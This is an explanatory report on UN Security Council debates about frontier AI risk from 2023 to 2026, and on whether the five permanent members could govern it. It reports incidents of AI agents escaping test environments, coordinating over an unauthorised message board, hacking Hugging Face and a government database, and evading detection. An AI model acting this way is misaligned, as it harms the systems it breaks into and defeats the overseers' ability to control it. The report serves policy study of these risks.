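# The UN Security Council and frontier AI risk: debates since 2023 and the role of the five permanent members

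## The Security Council, the veto and the risk in question

Member states of the United Nations have given its fifteen-member Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five countries, often called the P5, hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Any permanent member can defeat a draft resolution by voting against it.

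Since July 2023 the Council has met repeatedly on artificial intelligence. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety of the most capable systems, including the risk of people losing control of them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build such systems, spoke at the meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told members that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

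If that is even possibly right, could the five permanent members agree among themselves to use the Council to contain a catastrophic AI risk, and bring the rest of the world along? The answer depends largely on the rules for who can call a meeting, who can block a text, and what a text obliges anyone to do.

### Who votes, who blocks and who chairs

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each member has one vote, and a decision of substance needs nine votes in favour and no negative vote, or veto, from a permanent member. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain, and the text still passes if it gets its nine votes. In January 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, while four of the five permanent members abstained. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, on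 the Council practice website The Procedure of the UN Security Council, counts this as only the fourth such case. A resolution on AI could therefore pass even if some permanent members abstained.

The veto does not apply to procedural matters, which need only nine votes to pass. This rule is set out in *UN Security Council Working Methods*, by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Members have come to treat many matters as procedural. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* lists the contents and order of the agenda, invitations to outsiders and the adjournment of meetings, among others. No permanent member acting alone could therefore have kept AI off the agenda, or kept Sam Altman of OpenAI out of the chamber, but it can still block a resolution on AI by itself.

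Council members take turns chairing it as president, each for one month, in English alphabetical order. A member's turn comes every fifteen months, so an elected member presides once or twice during its term. The president proposes meetings, chooses their themes and circulates a concept note, which sets out the meeting's purpose and the questions speakers should address.

The Council presidency matters more for AI than for established subjects. The Council has no dedicated agenda item on new technologies and no regular cycle of reports that would bring them back before it, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) points out. AI therefore comes up when the member holding the presidency chooses to raise it, as France did in September 2026. Latvia, holding the presidency for the first time, chose technological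 change and conflict resolution as the theme of its main debate that November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

### What can come out of a meeting

From the most legal force to the least, the Council can end up with one of five things:

1. A binding decision. In Article 25 of the Charter every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. The strongest ones come under Chapter VII, which the Council can use once it has found a threat to the peace.
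2. A recommendation. This too is normally a resolution, and it faces the same vote and the same veto, but a state that ignores it breaks no obligation. The wording usually settles which kind of resolution it is: "decides" points to a duty, while "encourages" doesn't.
3. A presidential statement. This is a formal text in the Council's name, and all fifteen members must consent to it. It enters the official record and carries political weight, but it does not work as a command.
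4. A press statement. All fifteen must agree here as well, and the president then gives the text to journalists on the members' behalf. It is not a formal act of the Council.
5. A meeting with no text, which leaves behind the speeches and whatever people make of them.

A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution but can be harder to adopt, because a single elected member can block it, even though that member could be outvoted on a resolution. In 2021 Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity, consulted the other members one by one, and dropped the idea. Some members disagreed about how international law applies to state conduct in cyberspace, and there was concern about interfering with the General Assembly's own talks. In September 2026 members prepared what was to be the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks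 that were partly about new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

According to Security Council Report, the Council had adopted only one text devoted to technology by March 2026, a presidential statement on scientific developments in general. Switzerland drafted the statement, which dates from October 2024. In it, the Council committed to taking scientific advances into account more systematically. None of the Council's AI meetings up to March 2026 produced a resolution or presidential statement.

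Council members meet in several formats. In a briefing, invited officials or experts speak and the fifteen members respond, usually in public. In an open debate, other UN members can speak as well. In closed consultations, the fifteen talk without a published record, and any of them can raise a new matter under "any other business", as Estonia, Britain and the United States did in March 2020 over a cyberattack on Georgia. An informal interactive dialogue is a private conversation that can include people from outside the Council. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, mentions one that members held on 2 September 2026 on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. One or more Council members can also convene an Arria-formula meeting, which is informal and adopts nothing.

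Security Council Report counts 23 meetings devoted to technology since late 2016, nearly two-thirds of them Arria-formula meetings. It attributes the frequent use of that format partly to the political sensitivity of the subject.

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are examples today but won't be in two years, which makes the term hard to write into a rule. The UN also has no agreed definition of AI.

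Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. A clear example is a group using a model to guide it through building a biological weapon. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei raised this danger with the Council in September 2026, along with the danger of losing control of advanced models.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot reliably stop or correct. In March 2026 this was still mostly hypothetical in UN discussions, and Security Council Report described uncontrollable systems as a scenario that UN advisory bodies had raised. That July, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.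 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, retells the episode from an account by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The incident is a good example of AI systems acting against their operators' intentions, but a weaker example of systems that nobody can stop, because Hugging Face fought off the attack. It did so with help from a Chinese AI model that the company's co-founder said was less restricted than comparable American tools.

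Catastrophic AI risk means mass harm from either misuse or loss of control. The Council is more familiar with misuse, which has a culprit, because it has spent decades dealing with terrorists who seek better weapons. Loss of control may involve no enemy at all. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's design suits identifiable actors and conduct attributable to them, and that AI often involves neither. If an AI system escaped control, the closest thing to a responsible party could be a company in a permanent member's own territory.

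### Weapons are a different subject

Much of what diplomats have said about AI in the Council concerns its military use, rather than misuse of frontier models or loss of control. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Battlefield AI is broader and includes, for instance, software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets to an officer. In both cases a government or an armed group has chosen to use the system, and the system may be working as its makers intended. The two also have separate policy discussions. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that governments long approached military AI through autonomous weapons and have paid growing attention to the wider subject since 2023.

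The Council tends to discuss different AI risks together. At its open debate in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, numerous countries raised military AI, and autonomous weapons came up often, along with disinformation, cyberattacks and unequal access to technology. Stimson's analysts asked which AI issues the Council should handle. Secretary-General António Guterres also combined several issues in November 2026. He called for common baselines for frontier systems, but the first of the three risks he singled out was AI on the battlefield, and he repeated his demand for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

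States also discuss weapons outside the Security Council. A group of government experts in Geneva has worked on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in June 2026 UN members met there for their first UN-sponsored exchange on military AI as a whole (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

Loss of control and battlefield AI can overlap. Before the September 2026 meeting, The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* quoted a European diplomat as saying that the central issue was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war. That would involve both risks, as would a failure of AI inside a nuclear command system. Still, a rising number of Council meetings with "AI" in the title is weak evidence that members are working on catastrophic risk.

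### The General Assembly's track

The General Assembly has done most of the UN's work to build institutions for AI. Every state has one vote there, none has a veto, and resolutions on such matters are recommendations. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July 2024 a Chinese-sponsored one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. That September, in the Global Digital Compact, it promised two new bodies, which it set up in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. When they presented its first report, they declined to recommend policies because they said this would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member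 states together with companies and researchers in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is to meet again in New York in May 2027, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that its present mandate covers no session after that. When Latvia's ambassador took over the Council presidency, she said that writing global rules for AI is the Assembly's job and that the Council does not intend to do it.

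### Four conditions for a club

That leaves a narrower role for the Council, and it is the one that its admirers usually have in mind. A great-power club is a small group of powerful states that settles a problem among its members and gets other states to accept the result. For the five permanent members to work as one on catastrophic AI risk, four things would have to be true:

1. They control the thing they want to govern. For frontier AI this means authority over the companies that train the models and over the computing power those companies use. A promise of restraint from a state with no frontier developer costs that state little and changes little.
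2. They can talk in confidence. A government that admits to a dangerous capability, or to a system that got loose, is telling its rivals about a weakness. Few would do that in a public chamber, and the Council's formal meetings on AI have been public. Its private formats could serve, if the five chose to use them for this.
3. They can bind themselves. Each has to be able to accept a limit that it can't quietly drop later, and the others have to be able to check. The veto is a problem here, because a permanent member can block a resolution that would enforce the limit against it. Article 27 does tell a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on peaceful settlement and not in enforcement under Chapter VII.
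4. They can get others to comply. This is where the Council has something that a summit or a bilateral deal lacks, namely the legal power to bind every UN member. Whether governments would then obey, and make their companies obey, is a separate matter.

These conditions are a rough test for the evidence that follows. The five permanent members could do well on one and badly on another, and the conditions don't all have to be met in the same forum. For example, two governments that controlled most of the technology could reach a deal in private and go to the Council only afterwards to bring in other countries.

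## The Council's meetings on AI from 2023 to 2026

Britain held the Council presidency in July 2023 and used it to call the first formal meeting on AI. The British UN ambassador's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023) announced a briefing for 18 July and attached a three-page concept note with a theme, three questions and the speakers' names. The UN circulated the letter as a Council document on 17 July. Britain filed the meeting under "Maintenance of international peace and security", an existing agenda item broad enough to cover almost any theme. The United States and South Korea later used the same item for their AI meetings.

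Security Council Report lists three formal meetings on AI up to March 2026: one held by Britain, one by the United States in December 2024 and one by South Korea in September 2025. Neither China nor Russia had used its Council presidency to hold one. The closest China had come was an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies that it organised with Kenya and Mexico in May 2021 (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

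AI can also reach the Council without a president choosing it as a theme, because an affected state can ask for a meeting about an incident. Lebanon did so in September 2024 after communication devices exploded, and Poland did so a year later after drones entered its airspace. Security Council Report's examples of such meetings involve cyberattacks and drones, and none involves a frontier model.

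The other way is through terrorism, because the Secretary-General reports to the Council twice a year on Islamic State. In February 2026 Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, presented that report and warned that AI was increasingly fuelling radicalisation and recruitment, especially of the young, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). These reports provide a regular opportunity to raise terrorists' use of AI, but there is no regular opportunity to raise the safety of frontier models.

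The main formal meetings on AI, or on themes that took it in, up to 25 November 2026 were these:

| Date | Theme | Presidency and chair | Briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | AI: opportunities and risks | Britain (James Cleverly, foreign secretary) | António Guterres; Jack Clark, Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 21 October 2024 | Scientific developments | Switzerland | Robin Geiss, UN disarmament research institute, among others |
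| 19 December 2024 | AI | United States (Antony Blinken, secretary of state) | Guterres; Yann LeCun, Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford |
| 24 September 2025 | AI (open debate) | South Korea (President Lee Jae Myung) | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi, Stanford |
| 23 September 2026 | Safety of the most capable AI systems | France | Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic, among others |
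| October 2026 | Emerging technologies and maritime security (open debate) | Greece (Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis) | Courtenay Rattray, Guterres's chief of staff; Fareed Zakaria, journalist; Michail Bletsas, Greek cybersecurity authority |
| 24 November 2026 | Conflict resolution and technological change (open debate) | Latvia (President Edgars Rinkēvičs) | Guterres; Mirjana Spoljaric, Red Cross; Jenna Russo, International Peace Institute; Frederick Humphries, Microsoft |

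### Themes, questions and speakers

In Britain's concept note, Woodward listed biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction under the heading "AI frontier risks". She added that many leading experts thought more general AI, which nobody had yet built, could endanger humanity. But Britain left that fear out of its three questions. It asked how members could promote safe AI development while seizing the benefits, how AI could improve the UN's peace work, and how the Council could monitor and prevent the risk of AI making conflicts worse.

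Clark, one of the briefers, told the Council that two essential qualities made AI systems dangerous, their potential for misuse and their unpredictability, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. He said a system that helps people understand biology could also help them build a biological weapon. He considered AI systems unpredictable because users find purposes that developers never foresaw and because a system may itself start to behave chaotically after release. He said there were no agreed standards for testing for these problems, and he wanted governments to develop the ability to test for them instead of leaving it to companies like his own.

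Yi Zeng said more bluntly that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said that today's AI had no real understanding and that, in the long run, people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. At its first meeting on AI, the Council therefore heard warnings about both misuse and something close to loss of control from a founder of an American AI company and a scientist from a Chinese state academy.

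In December 2024 the United States raised a different concern, that governance itself could do harm. In its concept note, summarised in Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it asked how states could identify and reduce the risks of AI without creating a patchwork of rules that held back innovation and denied poorer countries the benefits. Its other questions dealt with responsible development, digital divides and safeguards for military use.

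At the July 2023 meeting, Guterres welcomed calls for a UN body on AI, but the advisory group he set up that October decided not to recommend a new agency for the moment. It said that if the risks grew, governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

South Korea's meeting in September 2025 was the Council's first open debate on AI. The questions South Korea posed, listed in Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were closer to the Council's own job. It asked which dangers from misuse were most immediate and how the Council could address them through its existing tools and mandates. It also asked how to keep AI within international law and how the Council could support work elsewhere. None of the listed questions was about loss of control.

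A year later France gave loss of control a central place in its meeting of 23 September 2026.

Greece held the next presidency and focused on shipping. It warned in its concept note that cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyber tools could let armed groups with little conventional strength disrupt sea trade on a large scale. It also said AI could help detect suspicious activity at sea and protect ports and undersea cables, according to Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة*. The European Union's ambassador told the debate that AI at sea must stay under human control, as Sada El-Balad's *الاتحاد الأوروبي* reported. He was discussing a tool for ships and sensors, a very different concern from a frontier model escaping its developer.

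Latvia's debate in November was wider in scope. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) described a programme that ranged from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery after war. Representatives of 85 UN members and six international organisations and bodies spoke, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026).

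### What members talked about

The speakers a president invites are a poor guide to what members themselves care about. The UN's summary of the July 2023 meeting covers all fifteen members' statements, which makes a rough count possible:

- Nine members raised weapons or military uses of AI.
- Seven raised its use in peacekeeping, peacebuilding, mediation or early warning.
- Six raised disinformation.
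- Two, China and Russia, raised poorer countries' access to technology.
- Two raised something catastrophic. Britain mentioned weapons of mass destruction, and Mozambique spoke of possible "catastrophic outcomes".

Many members appear more than once, and a summary leaves things out, so small differences between these numbers mean little. But no member in the summary took up Yi Zeng's point about superintelligence or Clark's about systems that turn unpredictable. Mozambique came closest, saying there was credible evidence of a real risk and calling for an agreement between governments to govern and monitor the use of AI.

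Two years later Bengio argued in much more detail for taking loss of control seriously. He told the Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and do no harm. He listed loss of human control alongside bioweapons, cyberattacks and the concentration of power, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Lee, who chaired the meeting, repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owners. The United States dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress.

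Other speakers discussed more immediate problems. Slovenia's president said that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become testing grounds for military technology. Pakistan's defence minister said that autonomous munitions had been used in its recent fighting with India, another nuclear-armed state, and that AI left leaders less time to step back from a crisis.

African governments worried most about being left out. Algeria's foreign minister said that the continent had 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". In 2023, the African members had talked mainly about peace operations, disinformation and weapons. Governments with no frontier developer and little computing power have reason to care more about access than about restraint, and any group made up of the five permanent members would have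 to win them over.

The November 2026 debate, held two months after France's meeting, suggests that the meeting changed the conversation only a little. SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026) highlights concerns about disinformation, danger to civilians, and wider and fiercer conflicts. India spoke about terrorists getting hold of AI and complained that export controls and licensing were denying technology to poorer countries, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

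Guterres was the exception. Besides calling for common baselines for frontier systems, he told members that the states with the most AI capability carried the most responsibility, as Javan Online reported in *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026). He asked those few powerful governments to set up direct lines of communication to prevent miscalculation and escalation, which they could do without a Council vote.

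### The informal meetings

On 19 December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on AI's impact on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. The meeting addressed only one of the most common concerns raised in July.

Greece, France and South Korea organised a broader Arria-formula meeting on 4 April 2025, co-sponsored by Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands. They wanted to discuss practical responses, including regulation and ways to keep AI capabilities from reaching military actors who should not have them, according to the United Nations' *Arria formula meeting organized by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea*. Yannis Mastrogeorgiou, the Greek government's head of strategic foresight, proposed an international observatory to monitor AI's risks and progress. He argued that national policies would not be enough once systems could make decisions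 and act on their own. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute suggested that the Council hold a yearly session to review the technology. The third briefer, UN information integrity adviser Charlotte Scaddan, spoke about false and hateful content.

Greece's ambassador proposed a smaller step that the Council could take by itself. Naftemporiki's *Προειδοποίηση Ελλάδας στον ΟΗΕ* reported that he wanted peacekeeping mandates to include the responsible use of AI, to protect both peacekeepers and civilians. Most participating members welcomed further work on AI, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One pointed out that some Council committees already review threats from new technologies and suggested that the whole Council do the same. Another insisted on state sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs.

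Council members held an informal interactive dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026. They had used this format for a new technology before, when Peru convened a dialogue on drones in July 2019. The format would suit a private exchange about dangerous capabilities, but the September dialogue was about AI's practical uses. The Center on International Cooperation regards the Council as "institutionally unwired" to deal with AI's risks or its opportunities.

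### What the Council adopted

Before 2024, the Council had mentioned technology in texts on other subjects. In a 2020 resolution and a 2021 presidential statement, for example, it promised to use new technology to help peacekeepers understand what was happening around them.

On 21 October 2024, the Council adopted a presidential statement, its first text about technology in its own right, in connection with a meeting on subjects ranging from AI to neurotechnology (Mishra, 2024, *The promise and peril of runaway technological advances*). Members agreed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law and that advances in several fields at once could speed up the growth of technology's capabilities, for good or ill. On sharing technology, the Council referred to "responsible and voluntary transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", which does not oblige anyone to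 share it.

In the statement, the Council committed only to taking scientific advances into account more systematically in its own work. All five permanent members consented to this, which shows they could agree that the subject deserved attention. Keeping the commitment depended on each month's president.

The next text, a joint statement on AI and international peace and security issued on 31 December 2025, came from only four members: Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece. They recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace, said that the use of AI must comply with international law, and undertook to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". They also urged governments and others to work together to anticipate and address new risks. As the Stimson Center points out, they took no direct position on how the world should govern AI, which allowed them to keep attention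 on the subject without starting a dispute over who is responsible for governing it.

A joint statement like this is not an act of the Council, and its commitments are political and apply only to the governments that made it. France was the only permanent member among them. Slovenia, which had started the initiative, was one of the four governments that promised to keep watching AI from inside the Council, but its two-year term ended that same day.

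In October 2026 all fifteen Council members voted for resolution 2832, a Greek draft on digital technologies and children in armed conflict that more than 90 states co-sponsored. In it the Council calls for an immediate end to the unlawful recruitment of children, including through digital technologies, and calls on states to build protection against digital risks into their child-protection systems. It also encourages measures to make digital service providers design safe products and limit children's exposure to harmful content and contacts, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

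So the five permanent members can all vote for a text that touches on how technology companies design their products. This one was easier to support because hardly anyone wants to defend recruiting children, and because Greece's ambassador assured members that it aimed to protect children, not to regulate the technical side of digital content. Its verbs, "calls" and "encourages", are also mild. A limit on training frontier models would lack these advantages, because it would directly restrict companies in some of the permanent members' own countries and would need stronger verbs to have much effect.

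There was still no sign of a resolution on frontier AI by 25 November 2026.

The Council now has a small group that works on new technology between presidencies. Yi Zeng had suggested a working group on AI in July 2023, and in March 2026 Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Sada El-Balad reported that Greece and Latvia announced a group under that name in the autumn, together with eight other Council members. It first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. Its task is to discuss the security effects of new technology and exchange expertise. Five of the Council's fifteen members were not among its founders. Greece's term ends in December 2026, so Latvia will need a new partner if two members are to keep leading the group.

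## The September 2026 meeting on loss of control

Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, chaired a Council meeting on loss of control of AI on 23 September 2026, in the week when heads of government come to New York for the General Assembly. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, he told reporters that France was devoting a meeting to the subject because some models had got out of control over the summer and entered technology companies' systems. Warnings about loss of control at the Council's earlier meetings on AI had been hypothetical.

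### The summer's incidents

The best-known incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages to programmers. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. ABC Color also names Google among the companies whose models got around the limits of their test environments.

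According to The Indian Express, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed files, some of them not public. The Center on International Cooperation identifies the target as a database of health statistics. The victim was a state, so the incident was closer to the Council's usual business than a break-in at a company.

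Barrot later wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that it would be naive to think governments had heard about every incident. That seems right, since much of what governments know comes from the companies.

The incidents show that the problem is not confined to one developer, but they provide little evidence about whether people could lose control on a scale that threatens whole countries. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the UN's scientific panel concluded a few days before the meeting that the Hugging Face case gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control.

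### France's questions and its case for the Council

France put four questions to members in its concept note, which ABC Color lists from Security Council Report's preview:

1. What risks do rapid advances in AI pose to world peace?
2. How should states and other actors respond?
3. What diplomatic and confidence-building measures could contain the threats?
4. How can anyone evaluate and verify these models as fast as companies develop them?

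Earlier presidencies had asked about misuse, conflict and unequal access, but none had asked the fourth question, how outsiders could check what a model can do. Any deal among the permanent members to limit their own companies would depend on the answer.

France also had to explain why the subject was a matter for the Security Council. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation says the technology would then fall within the Council's remit, because international security suffers if more people can mount a serious attack.

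France's argument is about misuse, but France had called the meeting because of systems that acted on their own. The two concerns overlap in cybersecurity, where an agent that breaks into a ministry can do the same damage whether or not anyone told it to. In biology and chemistry, the argument applies only if someone wants a weapon, so it doesn't settle whether an accident at a company, with no attacker, could count as a threat to the peace.

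Others saw a larger role for the Council. Before the meeting, a European diplomat told Reuters that the session's main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control of AI, and that these fell squarely within the Council's mandate, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei told members that the dangers were serious enough to concern the Council, not only ministries of economy or technology. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. He said that companies should develop AI no faster than people learn to understand, assess and control it, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN, Xinhua's Chinese service reported.

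### What the four briefers told the Council

Bengio was the first briefer to speak. He said that agents built by leading companies had acted against their instructions in recent months and tried to avoid detection, and that some of what they did would have been criminal if a person had done it. He named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He said the companies admit that their products carry catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solution.

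Bengio then addressed the companies' main excuse, that they are caught in a race. They argue that a developer that slows down alone falls behind without making the world safer, because its rivals carry on. Bengio replied, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He said the race was the result of the companies' own choices.

Altman and Amodei partly supported Bengio's point. Altman said that OpenAI had previously slowed development on its own over safety concerns, and Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary. But Amodei added that managing the risks was ultimately too big a job for any single company. This is compatible with what Bengio said, because a company can choose to slow down without binding the others. Bengio's point removes an excuse for the companies, but governments still have to work out how to get all companies to show restraint.

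Altman, who attended in person, described two ways in which AI could go badly wrong. People could lose control of the technology's future altogether, or a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its vision of the world on everyone else. He said that accountable governments had to shape the most important decisions and that laboratories in San Francisco should not make them alone. According to Arab News, he also reminded members that rival countries had cooperated on powerful new technologies before.

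Amodei spoke by video link, mainly about how fast AI was advancing. He said that four years earlier AI could barely write a line of code, and that it now wrote most of the code at Anthropic and had solved famous mathematical problems. He expected that another year or two of progress at this rate, possibly less, would produce what he called a country of geniuses in a data centre. He also spoke of benefits, including a molecular mechanism that Anthropic had just announced and that he thought might be useful in gene therapy.

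Delangue, also by video, disagreed with the others about the main danger. He told the Council that he worried less about powerful AI itself than about who has it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. He was concerned that attackers might have stronger AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries might have far more of it than everyone else. He had recent experience of the first problem, because Hugging Face had used AI to fight off the July attack. He proposed more open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. He also objected to reporting that makes AI sound human or borrows images from science fiction, because he thought it frightened people needlessly.

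His remedy looks stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A defender with a good model can find and repair weaknesses in software, sometimes within hours. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the potential victims have no comparable repair, and wider access would give more people the means to make one. Delangue and Amodei could therefore each be right about the danger he had in mind and still want opposite things from a government.

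Bengio, Altman and Delangue all raised concentration of power in their testimony. The subject is awkward for the permanent members, because five governments that together controlled frontier AI would also concentrate power, and Delangue's complaint about the divide between a few countries and the rest would apply to them.

### What the requests would need

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes in detail what the four asked for. Stanciuc is the source for Bengio's call for licensing. The right-hand column lists the minimum each request would need to take effect.

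| Request | Who made it | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | A statement to declare it; national law or a binding Council decision to enforce it |
| A common definition of an AI incident | Bengio | Technical cooperation |
| A system for reporting or disclosing serious incidents | All four | Technical cooperation; national law if companies must take part |
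| Common standards for measuring capabilities or testing for danger | Altman, Amodei | Technical cooperation |
| Secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses and threats | Altman | Technical cooperation |
| Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Bengio | Technical cooperation |
| Ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments | Amodei | Technical cooperation, then a treaty or binding decision to guarantee access |
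| No building of systems without strong evidence that they are safe | Altman | The companies' own restraint, or national law |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | National law |
| Compulsory sharing of full agent traces (records of what an agent did) | Delangue | National law |
| Wider use of open-source tools | Delangue | No new rule |

Much of the list is technical cooperation, which governments could begin without a Council vote. It also has the best chance of American support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global regulation at the meeting but was willing to share best practices. Technical work can still be contentious. If a company notices an agent reaching an outside server, stops it and finds no damage, other governments will hear of it only if it counts as an incident. Bengio's request for a common definition therefore matters a good deal for the reporting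 systems that all four wanted.

Licensing would constrain companies more. A company would normally need a government's permission before building or releasing a frontier model. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that government is the United States. The Council could encourage members to set up licensing, but US officials would have to write the rules and sometimes refuse applications. The same applies to requiring companies to hand over agent traces.

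Amodei offered the ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. He is probably right, because states banned biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s and few would defend making them with AI. For the same reason, a statement alone would change little. It would start to matter if governments then required developers to test their models for this danger and withhold any that failed.

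None of the four is reported to have asked for a binding Council decision, though Amodei's request on verification comes closest to needing one. To check a rival's promise about frontier AI, a state needs access to models, records or data centres on the rival's territory. A statement cannot provide that access, but a treaty could do so among the states that joined it. The Council could in principle require all states to give access, if no permanent member objected to opening its own companies to inspection.

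### The companies' interest in the warning

Altman and Amodei run companies that sell the technology they warned about, which is a reason to be careful with their testimony. An executive who says a product might endanger humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Large companies can meet testing and reporting rules more easily than small rivals can. When an executive calls the risk too big for any one company, he also spreads the responsibility for incidents that his own company's agents caused.

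Amodei's wider plans raise the same question. Earlier that month he had proposed common safety standards for the industry, with exceptions from antitrust law, according to ABC Color. Competitors might need such exceptions to agree on a slower pace, but a cartel would also want them.

Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people regard the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but answered that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had confirmed it. This reply is strong on the facts, because Hugging Face and the Australian government came forward as victims and neither had an obvious reason to advertise OpenAI's products. The scientific panel's finding adds less support than it may appear to, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and the two are therefore not independent sources.

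His reply doesn't support the forecasts or the proposed remedies. Documented break-ins don't show that a country of geniuses is a year or two away, and the Council has only the judgement of people like Amodei for that. Nor do they show which rules would help. Bengio asked for licensing, probably the request that would restrict developers most, and press accounts don't record any of the three executives asking the Council for it. Delangue has a commercial interest too, because Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models openly. The executives may still be right, but all this suggests that governments should accept their evidence about incidents more readily than their advice on regulation.

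### What followed

The meeting appears not to have produced a resolution, presidential statement or press statement; none on loss of control had come to light by early December 2026. Britain and France had supported regulation, China had called for pursuing development and security together, Russia had favoured control at the national level, and the United States had opposed a global scheme. A French draft would therefore have faced difficulties from the start.

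The Council is not known to have held a second meeting devoted to loss of control. The Greek and Latvian debates that autumn covered AI, but as one of several technologies and mostly in connection with armed conflict.

The Council's calendar partly explains this. According to Sada El-Balad, Latvia's ambassador has said that regular and compulsory meetings make up about 90 per cent of the Council's agenda, leaving each president room for one or two high-level events of its own. France will next hold the presidency around the end of 2027.

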